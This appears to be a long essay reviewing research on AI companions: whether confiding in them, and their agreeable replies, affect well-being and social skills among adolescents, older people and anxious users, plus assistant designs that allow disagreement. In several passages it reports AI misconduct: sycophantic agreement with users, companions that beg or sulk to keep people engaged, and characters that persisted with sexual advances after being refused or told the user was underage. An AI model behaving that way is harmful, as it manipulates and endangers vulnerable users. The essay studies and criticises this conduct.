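Those messages came from the best-known study to suggest that confiding in a companion is a bad sign. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first released it in 2025 as *The Rise of AI Companions*, and Nature Human Behaviour published it in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, asking them once about their use, their well-being, and how comfortable they were disclosing personal matters to chatbots.

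Greater willingness to disclose was associated with lower well-being only among people who said they used the chatbots mainly for companionship. In that group, people one standard deviation more willing to disclose scored about 0.30 points lower on well-being, compared with 0.08 points higher among people who used the chatbots mainly for something else. The difference between these two associations was 0.38 points (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.63). For comparison, single people scored about half a point lower than people in relationships.

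Only 11.8 per cent of participants, about 133 people, named companionship as their main purpose. Zhang and colleagues also used a broader measure that counted the 51 per cent who described a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". On that measure, the difference was 0.11 and not statistically significant. By the same calculation, disclosure among these users was associated with a change in well-being of about −0.01. The headline result therefore depends on a small group of users and one way of identifying them.

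Low well-being could easily lead people to disclose more. Among the donated chats, 60.8 per cent of high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress and 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts. Someone who is suicidal has more to confide than someone who is doing well, and would score lower on well-being whether or not she confided it. People with fewer friends and relatives to talk to were also more willing to disclose to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues accept that their survey can't establish which came first.

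In an article from Stanford University (2026), Zhang and her co-author Dora Zhao suggest why disclosure might do less good with an AI companion than with a person. A chatbot cannot confide anything in return, it may respond badly to an emotional confession, and its makers designed it to keep the conversation going. Zhang compares such companionship to a "social snack". These hypotheses are reasonable, but the survey did not test them.

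The one-year follow-up by Zhang and colleagues gives a little more information about the order of events. Users who were more willing to disclose at the first survey did not have significantly lower well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for starting well-being and later disclosure (−0.04). Willingness to disclose had a very small indirect link to lower well-being through continued disclosure (−0.02). But the researchers measured later disclosure and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness could again have come first. They also didn't test whether people who started out unhappy went on to confide more.

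The follow-up also provides some evidence against the fear that confiding in chatbots leads people to use them more. People who disclosed more at the start did not go on to use chatbots more heavily or more for companionship, although heavier users at the start did disclose more a year later.

The experiment by Ho and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of disclosing, because the researchers chose at random who would discuss a worry. Those participants felt relief, but this was shown only immediately after the conversation, and a human secretly wrote the replies. Confiding in a chatbot could bring relief at first and still lower well-being later, but the surveys so far give little reason to think it does.

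### Whether the confession goes any further

In the older clinical research, telling the computer was a step towards telling someone who could help. Lucas and colleagues built their virtual interviewer to screen patients and give clinicians truer information. A companion app usually has no clinician behind it, so any further step is up to the user.

Saying a shameful thing once may make it easier to say again. The woman could work out with the assistant how to tell her friend about the money, and then tell her. The experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn supports this for people who use an AI to prepare for a particular conversation. Someone who only wants the relief of confessing may have less reason to tell another person once she has told the assistant.

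There is some evidence of that. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had talked with an agreeable AI felt more strongly than others that they had already discussed the matter enough. Shi and colleagues found that a single conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. They also analysed a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

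Shi and colleagues conclude that these choices gradually draw people away from human connection. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they measured whom people said they would prefer to talk to. Someone who prefers an AI for some confidences might still tell her friends as much as before, or might tell the AI things she would otherwise have told no one. To learn whether talking to an AI replaces confiding in people or adds to it, researchers would have to ask what each person told to whom, and none of these studies did.

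The shift matters most for users who would otherwise have confided in a person. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), the report of a Stanford workshop co-organised with Anthropic, lists accessible support for people without other options among the benefits of companions, but leaves their net effect an open question.

### Non-judgement without agreement

People may gain a great deal from a listener who doesn't judge them, but that doesn't mean the listener should agree with them. People answer questions about drug use more frankly on a paper questionnaire than to an interviewer, without being assured that their drug use is fine. SimSensei asked questions and expressed sympathy in the same way to everyone, and people who thought it was automated were less afraid simply because they believed nobody was watching.

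So people disclose more to an assistant mainly because no one they know is listening, and that remains true when the assistant disagrees with the woman. If it tells her, "I can see why you kept quiet about the money, but your friend only knows that you cancelled," it will not repeat the story at a party or look at her differently over lunch. A friend who disagreed might do either, which is partly why people hide things from friends. Disagreement from an assistant should therefore discourage disclosure less than the same words from a person.

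A defender of agreeable assistants could answer that not judging people is separable from agreeing with them in theory but not in practice. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and feeling understood was one of the main reasons. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt less understood by an AI that challenged them than by one that agreed. If challenge makes people feel less understood, and people who feel less understood share less, then disagreement would reduce disclosure somewhat.

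Each step in that argument has some support, but no study here tested the whole argument by varying how much an AI disagreed and recording what people told it. Users also seem to want more than sympathy. In the privacy interviews, some people became suspicious when empathic language seemed to replace real help, and one said it came across as "skipping over the issue". The people with mental health disorders in *A Conditional Companion* valued an outlet that didn't judge them, but they also saw the lack of challenge as one of its limits.

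How an assistant disagrees probably matters too, as it did for the counsellors in the drinking study. The woman would presumably lose less confidence in an assistant that showed it had understood about the money before mentioning the friend than in one that opened with a verdict.

An assistant could also avoid the risk by giving no verdict, as SimSensei did. The need to keep people talking therefore justifies staying neutral, but not telling the woman she was right. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often take neutrality as quiet approval.

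People disclose before they hear the reply, so a single disagreement can't take back what the woman has already typed. The harder problem is that if she learns the assistant weighs her friend's side, she may start to tidy up her story on the second evening, for instance by leaving out that she knew about the money two months before she cancelled. Gratch and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people grew more concerned with looking good the longer they dealt with a virtual human, but less concerned the longer they dealt with a text-based system. People might therefore become less candid over time with an assistant that has a face and a name, even if it never disagreed with anyone.

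## Working out who stands to lose and who to gain

The woman with the cancelled holiday has a friend to ring and plenty of practice with awkward phone calls. A 14-year-old may have made up with a friend only a few times. A housebound widower may have nobody left to quarrel with, and someone with severe social anxiety may have friends but be too frightened to ring them. Their losses from using an assistant depend on which friction it removes and whether they would otherwise have faced it, and their gains vary just as much.

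### Adolescents

Critics worry most about adolescents because they are still learning social skills such as apologising and handling quarrels. An adult who stops apologising for a year can presumably pick it up again, but a teenager who never learned has no earlier skill to recover. The problem could also grow over time, since a teenager who handles quarrels badly may keep fewer friends and so get less practice.

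This argument assumes that young people learn to negotiate by quarrelling, but researchers studying children's quarrels could not confirm this. A teenager is also harder to isolate than an adult. School puts her in a room with 25 people she did not choose, and she goes home to parents who may disagree with her about her bedtime. An AI companion could more easily replace her evening calls to friends than her school day. A man of 40 who lives alone and works from home could avoid far more friction.

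Surveys give very different figures for how many teenagers are involved. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion. The organisation reviews media for families and supports banning companions for minors. According to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), Common Sense Media defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The figure would therefore include a teenager who had joked with a fictional character once for ten minutes.

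*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 12 per cent of teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. De Freitas cites the same figure from the Common Sense Media survey for emotional or mental health support, the use that matters most here. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites another national survey that found 18 per cent used AI for personal and relational support.

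Two later surveys produced higher figures: Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and a Gallup poll described in Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

| Survey | Whom it asked | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17 | Had ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | Had used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
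| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | The same teenagers | Had used one for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17 | Had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | About 32% |
| Gallup, reported by Gault in November 2026 | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Had used AI as a companion | 33% |

The 32 per cent figure comes from multiplying the 86 per cent of children who use AI by the 37 per cent of those users who had discussed their feelings with it. It is not evidence that confiding has nearly tripled since 2025, because the surveys used different questions and covered different age groups.

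Press coverage has also exaggerated how much teenagers prefer AI to their friends. Education Week (2025) reported that about a third of teenage companion users found conversations with AI more satisfying than time with friends. KTVU's *Bay Area study finds 31% of teens find AI chats* divides that third into 10 per cent who found them more satisfying and 21 per cent who found them about equally satisfying.

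The Gallup poll gives some idea of what young people might otherwise be doing. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most had somebody they could have talked to instead of an assistant. But six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when they are lonely. A 16-year-old who talks to an assistant instead of watching short videos until midnight loses hardly any friction, and she may at least have to find words for what is wrong.

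Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but could not tell which led to the other. The 2026 Common Sense Media survey has the same limitation. Among children who found it harder to make friends, 48 per cent had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI and 47 per cent had used it to practise conversations or social skills, compared with 31 and 37 per cent of those who did not find it hard at all. Children who struggle to make friends have the most to gain from practice and probably the fewest other chances to get it, but they may also be the most tempted to use AI only for comfort.

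If the argument about life stages is right, the youngest users have the most to lose. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. Many of these children may have used them only for homework or jokes.

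### What young users report

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely written by teenagers. One user practised romantic conversations with an AI character and then found the confidence to confess their feelings to a crush. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. A third said the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations.

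Some users described characters that kept making sexual advances after being told to stop or told that the user was underage. The danger here is that users learn a refusal can be ignored, which is a different problem from too little friction.

The posts can't show how common any of these experiences are. The researchers' search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems. They also used a model to select passages and told it to prioritise subjects such as dependence, loneliness and the replacement of human support. Problems would therefore be prominent in the collection even if most teenage users had none.

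*The Arc of Artificial Romance* draws on interviews with 16 people who had AI partners between the ages of 18 and 25. One started texting a companion during exams, then stopped joining calls with friends and spent every night texting it. Another turned to a character after a break-up, saw more of her friends as she recovered, and deleted the app about two months later. Both started during a difficult time, but only the first described giving up time with friends for the companion.

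Participants also said that these relationships had raised their expectations of future partners, which could be a gain or a loss. If a woman leaves an unkind boyfriend because her AI companion has shown her what considerate treatment is like, she has probably gained. But if she leaves a kind one because he is too tired to talk one night, she is holding him to a standard no person could meet. Some participants felt more confident about waiting for someone who would treat them well, while others had become less interested in relationships with people at all.

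These are reports of experience, and development has to be measured separately. A boy may feel more confident and still sulk whenever a friend contradicts him. To measure development, researchers could film teenagers discussing a real disagreement with a parent, as Joseph Allen and colleagues did, and film them again two years later. They could then compare companion users with non-users who had argued equally well at the start. Neither study did anything like this, so the idea that companions stunt teenagers' social skills is still a prediction, though a reasonable one. If it is correct, waiting for proof could do harm.

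### Older and housebound people

Zohar and colleagues would not deny a companion to an 85-year-old widow without family or friends. If she really has nobody, they are surely right, because the companion isn't keeping her from talking to anyone else. But many people who seem isolated still have some friction in their lives. A widow who seems alone may have a carer who arrives late, a neighbour who parks across the drive, or a son who rings on Sundays and talks mostly about himself. A housebound woman of 30 with a chronic illness may also have plenty of friction, if she has a dozen close friends online and falls out with one of them every month.

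Critics would most readily accept AI companions for older people, who are the least likely to use them at present. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 1 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over used chatbots for companionship and 2 per cent for emotional support or advice, compared with 7 and 20 per cent of adults under 30.

In 2022 Chris Papadopoulos and colleagues reported a trial in which some older residents of care homes in England and Japan had a talking robot called Pepper for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Emotional well-being improved more among those with a robot than among those who received only their usual care, but the difference in loneliness was not statistically significant. Only 33 residents completed the trial, so it could easily have missed a real effect on loneliness. The gain in well-being may also have come from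 novelty, or from the extra attention that came with the robot and the research team.

Another trial suggests that a machine can increase contact between people. In 2013, Hayley Robinson and colleagues reported on 40 residents of a New Zealand retirement home, some of whom spent time with Paro, a robotic seal, over 12 weeks. Those residents became less lonely relative to the others, and the seal drew more residents into conversation than the home's dog did. Paro can't talk, so the trial didn't test whether agreeable replies help people. The residents could also discuss Paro with one another, unlike a widow using an app alone at home.

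The greater risk for her may be that other people withdraw. If her son sees that she has company in the evenings, he may start ringing only every other Sunday. She would not have chosen the companion over him, so a survey of her preferences would show no change. He would also hear less often from one of the few people who will tell him that he never listens. A good trial with older people would therefore count calls and visits from relatives as well as the user's own attempts to reach people.

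De Freitas raises a different concern, that companions that act hurt or needy could have a particular hold on older people who have lost the relatives or pets they cared for. A man who nursed his wife for ten years might find it very hard to say goodnight to a companion that begs him to stay. De Freitas offers no direct evidence for this. A developer could prevent the problem by stopping the companion from begging, and users would still have its company.

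### Socially anxious people

Someone with social anxiety fears that other people will judge or reject them. Skipping a party brings immediate relief, which makes them more likely to skip the next one. They also never find out whether anyone would have laughed at them, so the fear persists.

A safety behaviour is a precaution someone takes in a feared situation to prevent the disaster they expect, such as rehearsing every sentence or avoiding eye contact. If the situation goes well, they credit the precaution and remain just as afraid of going without it. Exposure therapy counters both habits by having people face what they fear. For example, a student who expects his classmates to sneer at him might ask one of them for her notes, without rehearsing, and compare her response with what he predicted.

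Qi and Zhao (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*. They argue that students who ask a chatbot instead of a teacher get relief from the fear of judgement but never learn that criticism is manageable. They call this a safety behaviour, though it is closer to avoidance. A student who had an assistant write every message to his classmates would be a clearer example of a safety behaviour, because he would still be dealing with people but could credit the assistant whenever they were friendly.

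Qi and Zhao compared 30,000 turns of text from a chatbot site and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and found that people almost entirely dropped hedging and politeness with the chatbot. This does not test the argument, because they did not measure whether these people were anxious or became more so. The forums also expect people to show what they have already tried before asking for help, which would make their questions sound humbler even if the writers were not afraid.

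Clinical research gives the argument some support. In a 1995 study of eight patients with social phobia, Adrian Wells and colleagues found that exposure to feared situations reduced anxiety more when patients dropped their safety behaviours. But when Ann Meulders and colleagues pooled studies of various fears in 2016, they found no strong evidence for either removing or allowing safety behaviours during exposure. These precautions may prolong a fear, but they may also make a frightened person more willing to start facing it.

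That leaves room for the opposite argument, that an easy listener is a first step. Exposure often starts with something only mildly frightening and works upwards. The student could tell an assistant that he has no friends on his course, practise asking for the notes, and then ask a classmate. But he already knows the assistant won't sneer, so while he can practise his words with it, he can't find out how his classmates will react.

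A 2016 trial by Isabel Kampmann and colleagues comes close to comparing practice with artificial people and practice with real ones. They randomly assigned 60 people with social anxiety disorder to exposure through conversations with virtual characters, exposure in real situations, or a waiting list. Both treatments reduced social anxiety compared with waiting, but exposure in real situations worked better, and only it reduced fear of negative evaluation compared with the waiting list. So practice with artificial people can help, though less than practice with real people. However, a therapist guided the participants, and users of companion apps have no therapist to decide when they are ready to move on.

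The experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn also supports the first-step argument, because people who used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. The participants were not selected for social anxiety, so the result may not carry over to people whose fear is much stronger. It is still relevant to them, because starting the conversation is what an anxious person finds hardest.

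Over time, it should become clear whether an assistant is helping the student approach people or avoid them. If he needs an hour of rehearsal before his first message to a classmate, ten minutes before his fifth and none before his tenth, the assistant has probably helped him. If he still can't message a classmate without it after three months, it has become a safety behaviour. If he has stopped messaging classmates, he is avoiding people, however well his conversations with the assistant are going.

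### Whether vulnerable users are affected more

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, the agreeable AI had no detectably stronger effect on people with weaker social networks for any of the main outcomes they checked, including the preference for taking personal problems to friends and family. This does not support the common assumption that companions do the most harm to users with few friends. However, they did not check whether the effect on satisfaction with social life was stronger for this group.

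The result counts against a large difference between the two kinds of user, but comparing effects between groups takes far more people than detecting an overall effect. If each version of the AI had about 340 users, and we split them into halves by the strength of their social ties, the difference between the effects in the two halves would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.30. So if the agreeable AI had changed the preferences of the less connected half by d = 0.30 and those of the better connected half by only 0.08, the trial would probably have missed the difference.

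The losses may not follow a simple pattern, because isolated people may rely on a companion more but have fewer conversations with friends for it to replace. These tendencies could roughly cancel out on average even if some isolated users lost a great deal.

The trial included no adolescents, and its participants came from an online panel of paid volunteers, which may include few people who are too anxious to ring a friend. It therefore doesn't show that AI companions are safe for either group. But the evidence also doesn't establish that lonely users are harmed most, and the best direct test so far found no sign of it.

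### Judging an individual case

Knowing that a user is young, old or anxious leaves most of the matter open. A parent, a relative or the user could ask:

1. What would this person do tonight without the assistant? Ringing a friend, scrolling through videos and lying awake are very different alternatives.
2. What friction would that involve, and is it worth keeping? A boy who talks to an assistant instead of answering a bully has lost nothing.
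3. Where else do they get practice, and how much do they still need?
4. What can they now say or do that they couldn't before, and have they done it with a person?
5. Over the past few months, have they approached people more often or less often, and have those people changed how often they get in touch?

Two 15-year-olds who spend 40 minutes a night with the same AI companion can fare quite differently. One complains to it about his brother, then makes up with his brother over breakfast and plays football on Saturday. The other has not answered her best friend's messages since September. Her parents would learn more by asking about that friend than by tracking how long she spends with the companion.

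## Designing an assistant that leaves room for disagreement, and testing it

Developers decide how an assistant replies to someone who describes a quarrel, but they can't know whether that person has a friend to ring. Suppose the woman with the cancelled holiday writes: "I cancelled our trip three weeks before we were due to fly. I couldn't afford it, but she doesn't know that. She's hardly spoken to me since, and I think she's being dramatic. I wasn't wrong, was I?"

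An agreeable assistant would tell her that she did what she had to and that a real friend would understand. A developer could choose any of these replies instead:

| Design | Reply |
|---|---|
| Remove unearned agreement | "That sounds miserable. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell you who was wrong. What did you say to her when you cancelled?" |
| Raise the absent person's side | "That sounds miserable. She doesn't know about the money, though. What do you think she believes the reason was?" |
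| Disagree openly | "I can see why you cancelled, and why you kept quiet about the money. But I don't think she's being dramatic. She lost a holiday and doesn't know why." |
| Rehearse the conversation | "Do you want to practise telling her? I'll play her, and I'll be annoyed with you to begin with." |
| Send her back to her friend | "Only she can tell you how she feels about it now. Could you ring her tonight?" |

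One assistant could combine all five over an evening, but the evidence for them differs a good deal.

### Withholding agreement and speaking for the friend

Removing unearned agreement is the most cautious change because the assistant doesn't have to work out who was in the wrong. A neutral reply would be fair to the woman even if she had behaved well. But the measured benefits of neutral replies over agreement are small. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were slightly more satisfied with their social lives over three weeks, but that people blamed the other person no less after one conversation.

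Agreement is also hard to remove from conversations about someone's private life. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems to its users. Participants easily distinguished bots built to flatter from bots built not to (d = 2.32). But the less sycophantic bots scored 3.04 for uncritical agreement in personal conversations, compared with 2.39 in those about moral questions. Users may read ordinary sympathy as agreement when they are discussing their own lives.

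Raising the friend's side gives the woman something to think about without judging her. In her Kroc Institute essay, Slachmuijlder compares this with the work of peacebuilders, who engage actively with every side of a conflict instead of staying neutral. She also describes a standard the researcher Jonathan Stray proposed, under which an AI system succeeds if people on opposing sides agree that it represented their views fairly. A developer could apply that standard to quarrels by showing the friend the reply and asking whether it was fair to her.

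The drawback is that the assistant has to guess what the friend thinks and may guess wrong. The question in the table avoids this by asking the woman to guess instead. A worse problem arises when the absent person is violent or controlling, since inviting someone to see his point of view could encourage them to put up with him.

Open disagreement has the most direct experimental support, from the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues. But the disagreeing AI both condemned the user's behaviour and mentioned the other person more often, so the experiment can't show which made people more willing to apologise. If mentioning the other person was enough, a developer could get the same benefit without having the AI condemn the user.

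Disagreement made the AI less popular, too. Participants in the live chat rated the agreeable AI's replies about half a point higher in quality on a seven-point scale, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. An assistant that has only the user's account will also sometimes disagree with users who were right, and they can't easily tell when this happens.

Sending the woman back to her friend is the only one of the five designs that meets the constitutive claim, because no reply from an assistant can replace the friend's forgiveness. It also fits the main theme of the Stanford workshop report by Linthicum and others, that companions should be practice for human relationships, not a replacement for them. But the reply can sound dismissive, and it doesn't help someone who has no one to call. No trial seems to have tested this design on its own.

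Companions also have no natural stopping point. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) discusses users who feel guilty about leaving a companion that seems to depend on them. It mentions the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet. Some Tamagotchis died of neglect, which upset the children who owned them, but others grew up, found a partner and left. An assistant could similarly end the conversation once the woman knows what she wants to say, so that she isn't still polishing her explanation at midnight.

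### Rehearsing a hard conversation

Researchers have studied rehearsal more than any other design. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023; presented at a 2024 conference) describes an early example, a conflict simulator built on GPT-4. The simulator draws on a theory that sorts what people say in disputes into appeals to interests (what each side needs), rights (rules and fairness) and power (threats). Under this theory, it is better to stay with interests, because threats tend to provoke more threats.

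Shaikh and colleagues found that GPT-4 made a poor opponent when they only asked it to play one. It offered compromises early, even when the user had done nothing to earn them. When they had the model estimate before each reply how close the dispute was to a resolution, it became too stubborn and stayed angry whatever the user tried. In the version that worked, the model first chose a strategy for the character, such as a threat or a proposal, and also kept a running estimate of how the conflict was going. Its characters gave way only after the user had appealed to interests several times. A developer who wanted an assistant to play the angry friend would have to solve the same problem, because the woman gets no practice if the friend forgives her at her first sentence.

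The researchers tested the simulator on 40 people. All of them received a four-minute video and a written summary of the strategies, and half could also practise with the simulator. Everyone then had a ten-turn text argument with a researcher who didn't know which group they were in:

| Average uses in the final argument | Practised with the simulator | Video and summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to interests | 3.0 | 1.5 |
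| Concrete proposals | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Threats and coercion | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Appeals to rights | About 0 | 0.5 |

The two groups did about equally well on a quiz about the theory, so the practice seems to have taught people to use strategies that both groups could already name. This is encouraging because people who find it hard to apologise usually know that they should.

However, the argument was a role-play held straight after the training, with no real holiday at stake. The researcher also followed the same theory as the simulator, answering threats with threats and giving way to repeated cooperation, so the test rewarded what the training had taught. A real friend might respond to a well-phrased appeal to her interests by asking why the woman sounds so formal. People in the comparison group could also finish their training sooner, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer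 on the task.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, ran a much larger trial. Each of 968 people had three conversations with AI characters who were in trouble, such as someone who had just lost a job. Between conversations, some received personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched short videos, some had both and some had neither. The researchers counted how many people improved by more than measurement error could explain:

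| Between conversations | Share who reliably improved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9% |
| Short videos | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 21.6% |
| AI coach and videos | 26.3% |

People who practised without feedback hardly improved. This weakens the common defence that companions give lonely people practice, because most companions never tell users how they came across. Even with the coach, nearly four in five people showed no reliable improvement, though they had only three short conversations in which to improve.

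Kumar and colleagues used a language model to score improvement in conversations with AI characters during the same session. Human judges later preferred the higher-scoring conversations, which makes the scores more credible. But the trial can't show whether anyone was kinder to a real friend the following week. It also taught people to comfort someone whose troubles they hadn't caused, which is easier than listening to someone they have hurt.

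### Whether practice carries over to people

Trials with autistic people come closer to testing this, partly because getting skills to carry over to other settings is a long-standing problem in social-skills training. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) cites an analysis of 52 intervention studies that found the realism of the training was among the strongest predictors of whether a skill transferred.

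Researchers at Stanford built Noora, a chatbot that makes a remark such as "I'm feeling really tired lately" and grades the user's reply. If the reply isn't supportive, Noora suggests a better one. Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025) describes a trial in which 15 people were asked to do ten of these exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks, while another 15 waited. Before and after the four weeks, everyone had a video call with a member of the research team, who worked similar remarks into the conversation.

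The Noora group's share of supportive replies to the human partner rose from about 17 to 51 per cent, while the waiting group's barely changed, according to Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*. Dolan also describes a study of three autistic interns at a hospital, whose job coaches included similar remarks in ordinary conversation at work. One intern responded with empathy about half the time before he started using Noora and 75 to 100 per cent of the time afterwards. The other two also improved.

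These are the best results so far on carry-over, because they measured replies to people. But the samples are tiny, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. The skill is also narrow, since a supportive answer to a tired colleague takes one or two sentences and the colleague isn't angry. The review *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* calls the role of conversational agents in autism intervention "at present speculative". That is too harsh on the Noora trial but fair for anything more complicated than what Noora teaches. The registry entry *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism* lists a planned enrolment of 540 for Stanford's research on the app, which would allow a much firmer estimate.

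Other systems have less evidence behind them. *SocialWise* (2026) piloted an AI role-play tool with 34 autistic adults, who rated its helpfulness 4.15 out of 5 on average. Half said it reduced their anxiety in real conversations, but the pilot had no comparison group and nobody observed those conversations. *NeuroWise* (2026) has non-autistic people practise with a simulated autistic partner, while a display shows how their messages affect the partner's stress. The usual roles are reversed because misunderstandings have two sides and the autistic person shouldn't have to do all the adapting.

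None of this research supports relying on a companion. Lynn Koegel, who helped create Noora, said in Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* that her team was trying to make conversation with people easier, not to make the AI "a friend or a companion." Noora gives short exercises on one skill and then stops.

For the woman with the holiday, the best-supported benefit of rehearsal is still that it helps get the conversation started, as Maheshka, Folk and Dunn found. A sensible rehearsal would therefore be short. The assistant would play the friend as annoyed, tell the woman afterwards that she had spent six sentences explaining and none apologising, and then suggest that she ring her friend.

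### Mending a bad moment with the assistant

An assistant that disagrees with people will sometimes upset them, and it then needs to notice and recover. The therapy research describes how a person does this, and two recent studies tested whether language models can do it too.

In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot, each containing at least one type of rupture from a standard coding manual. They asked three models and 22 mental health experts to name the type. All three models chose the right broad category every time, while the experts chose it 73 per cent of the time. The models scored between 90 and 100 per cent on the 14 specific types, and the experts scored 56 per cent.

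The models' scores probably overstate their skill. Lee and colleagues adapted the conversations from the manual, so a model that matched phrases to textbook definitions would do very well. The experts hesitated more because they wanted information that wasn't in the text, such as whether a user who gave short answers always wrote that way. Every conversation also contained a rupture, so the study shows that models can recognise "You're probably right" as deference when asked what is wrong, but not that they would notice it unprompted.

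The experts thought the models' repair attempts were only moderately effective. The models tended to move to problem-solving too quickly, and they used a narrow range of strategies. Gemini, for instance, responded by changing the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations. The experts did not rate repairs written by other experts, so we can't tell how far behind a competent therapist the models were.

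*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested repair over whole conversations. The study used GPT-6 Luna to simulate 228 therapy sessions between an AI counsellor and an AI client. Each client had a hidden state that worsened when the counsellor did something the client was sensitive to, such as pressing for details. The counsellor saw only the conversation. It detected 97 per cent of major ruptures and 81 per cent of minor ones within two turns, with few false alarms. It resolved 55 of the 57 major ruptures counted.

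These figures show that the system works as its designers intended, but Chai and colleagues warn against applying them to real counselling. The simulated clients show strain in a few assigned ways and recover when the counsellor takes steps that the simulator's rules define as repair. Twenty licensed therapists who read samples rated the counsellor's responses 3.54 out of 5 on average, roughly in line with the experts' lukewarm verdict in the other study.

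After a repair in the simulation, the counsellor recorded what the client had objected to. Of these limits, 75 concerned how an activity was done and 17 ruled out the activity itself. When the limit was only on how, the counsellor could continue the same work more gently. An assistant could do the same if the woman complained that it had taken her friend's side too fast. It could admit that it hadn't asked about the money first and still maintain, as the invented therapist did, that her friend had reason to be hurt.

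### Synthetic resonance and the band of productive friction

Richard Fabes, a specialist in human development at Arizona State University, has proposed a model of how much an assistant should challenge people. Fabes (2026), in *Synthetic resonance*, uses that term for a relationship that feels meaningful to the user although the AI system feels nothing. He argues that such a relationship produces growth only when friction, written κ, stays within a band:

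κ_min < κ < κ_max

Below the band, the user meets too little challenge to change, and above it she becomes defensive or leaves. The limits differ between people and from moment to moment, so the system would have to keep re-estimating them from the user's wording, tone, pauses and the topics she avoids. Fabes wants it to react faster to too much ease than to too much challenge, because products designed to keep people engaged tend to become too easy. If the woman spent a week telling the assistant that it understood her better than her friends did, the system would respond by bringing up her friend's side. If that upset her, it would acknowledge the misjudgement, ease off and try again later.

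The model is untested. Fabes gives no unit for κ and no procedure for finding either limit, so the model is as hard to refute as the inverted U that Zohar and colleagues propose. He wrote the paper with an AI system designed on these principles and calls the result an instance of the framework, but a productive collaboration on a manuscript is weak evidence about friendships.

Fabes would consider a system built this way a failure if its users became more isolated, more dependent on AI or less tolerant of disagreement from people, however much they enjoyed using it. He predicts that successful users will talk to the system more at first, then level off, then use it less as they turn to other people. Usage figures alone couldn't confirm this, because people who got bored would show the same pattern.

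Fabes says that users need not be seeking growth or know that the system is adjusting the friction, which also raises a question of consent. Someone who came for comfort might reasonably resent a companion that became less comforting because she had seemed too content. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about where protecting adult users becomes paternalism. Telling users about the adjustment and letting them turn it off would answer much of the objection, though many might then turn it off.

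### What developers' rules say

Some developers have published rules that encourage this kind of design. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", according to the Kroc Institute essay. Slachmuijlder reads this as putting users' long-term well-being ahead of short-term satisfaction. The constitution also allows Claude to support people who rely on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells its models not to be sycophantic.

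These rules favour open disagreement and sending people back to their friends. But they describe what a company intends, and its models may behave differently. A reader judging an assistant should therefore test how it replies to quarrels rather than rely on its developer's rules.

### How these designs can fail

A developer who misunderstands the critics could build an assistant that sulks. Companion apps already stage such conflicts to keep people talking. These conflicts are recognizable because they concern the assistant's supposed feelings rather than the user's dealings with other people, and they tend to appear when the user is trying to leave. Acting annoyed in a rehearsal is different, because the user asked for it and knows when it will end.

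An assistant can also become contrarian if its developer rewards disagreement. The two-sided test for moral sycophancy would detect this too, because a contrarian assistant would blame both people. It would call the woman selfish for canceling and her friend selfish for minding, even when one of them had plainly behaved well.

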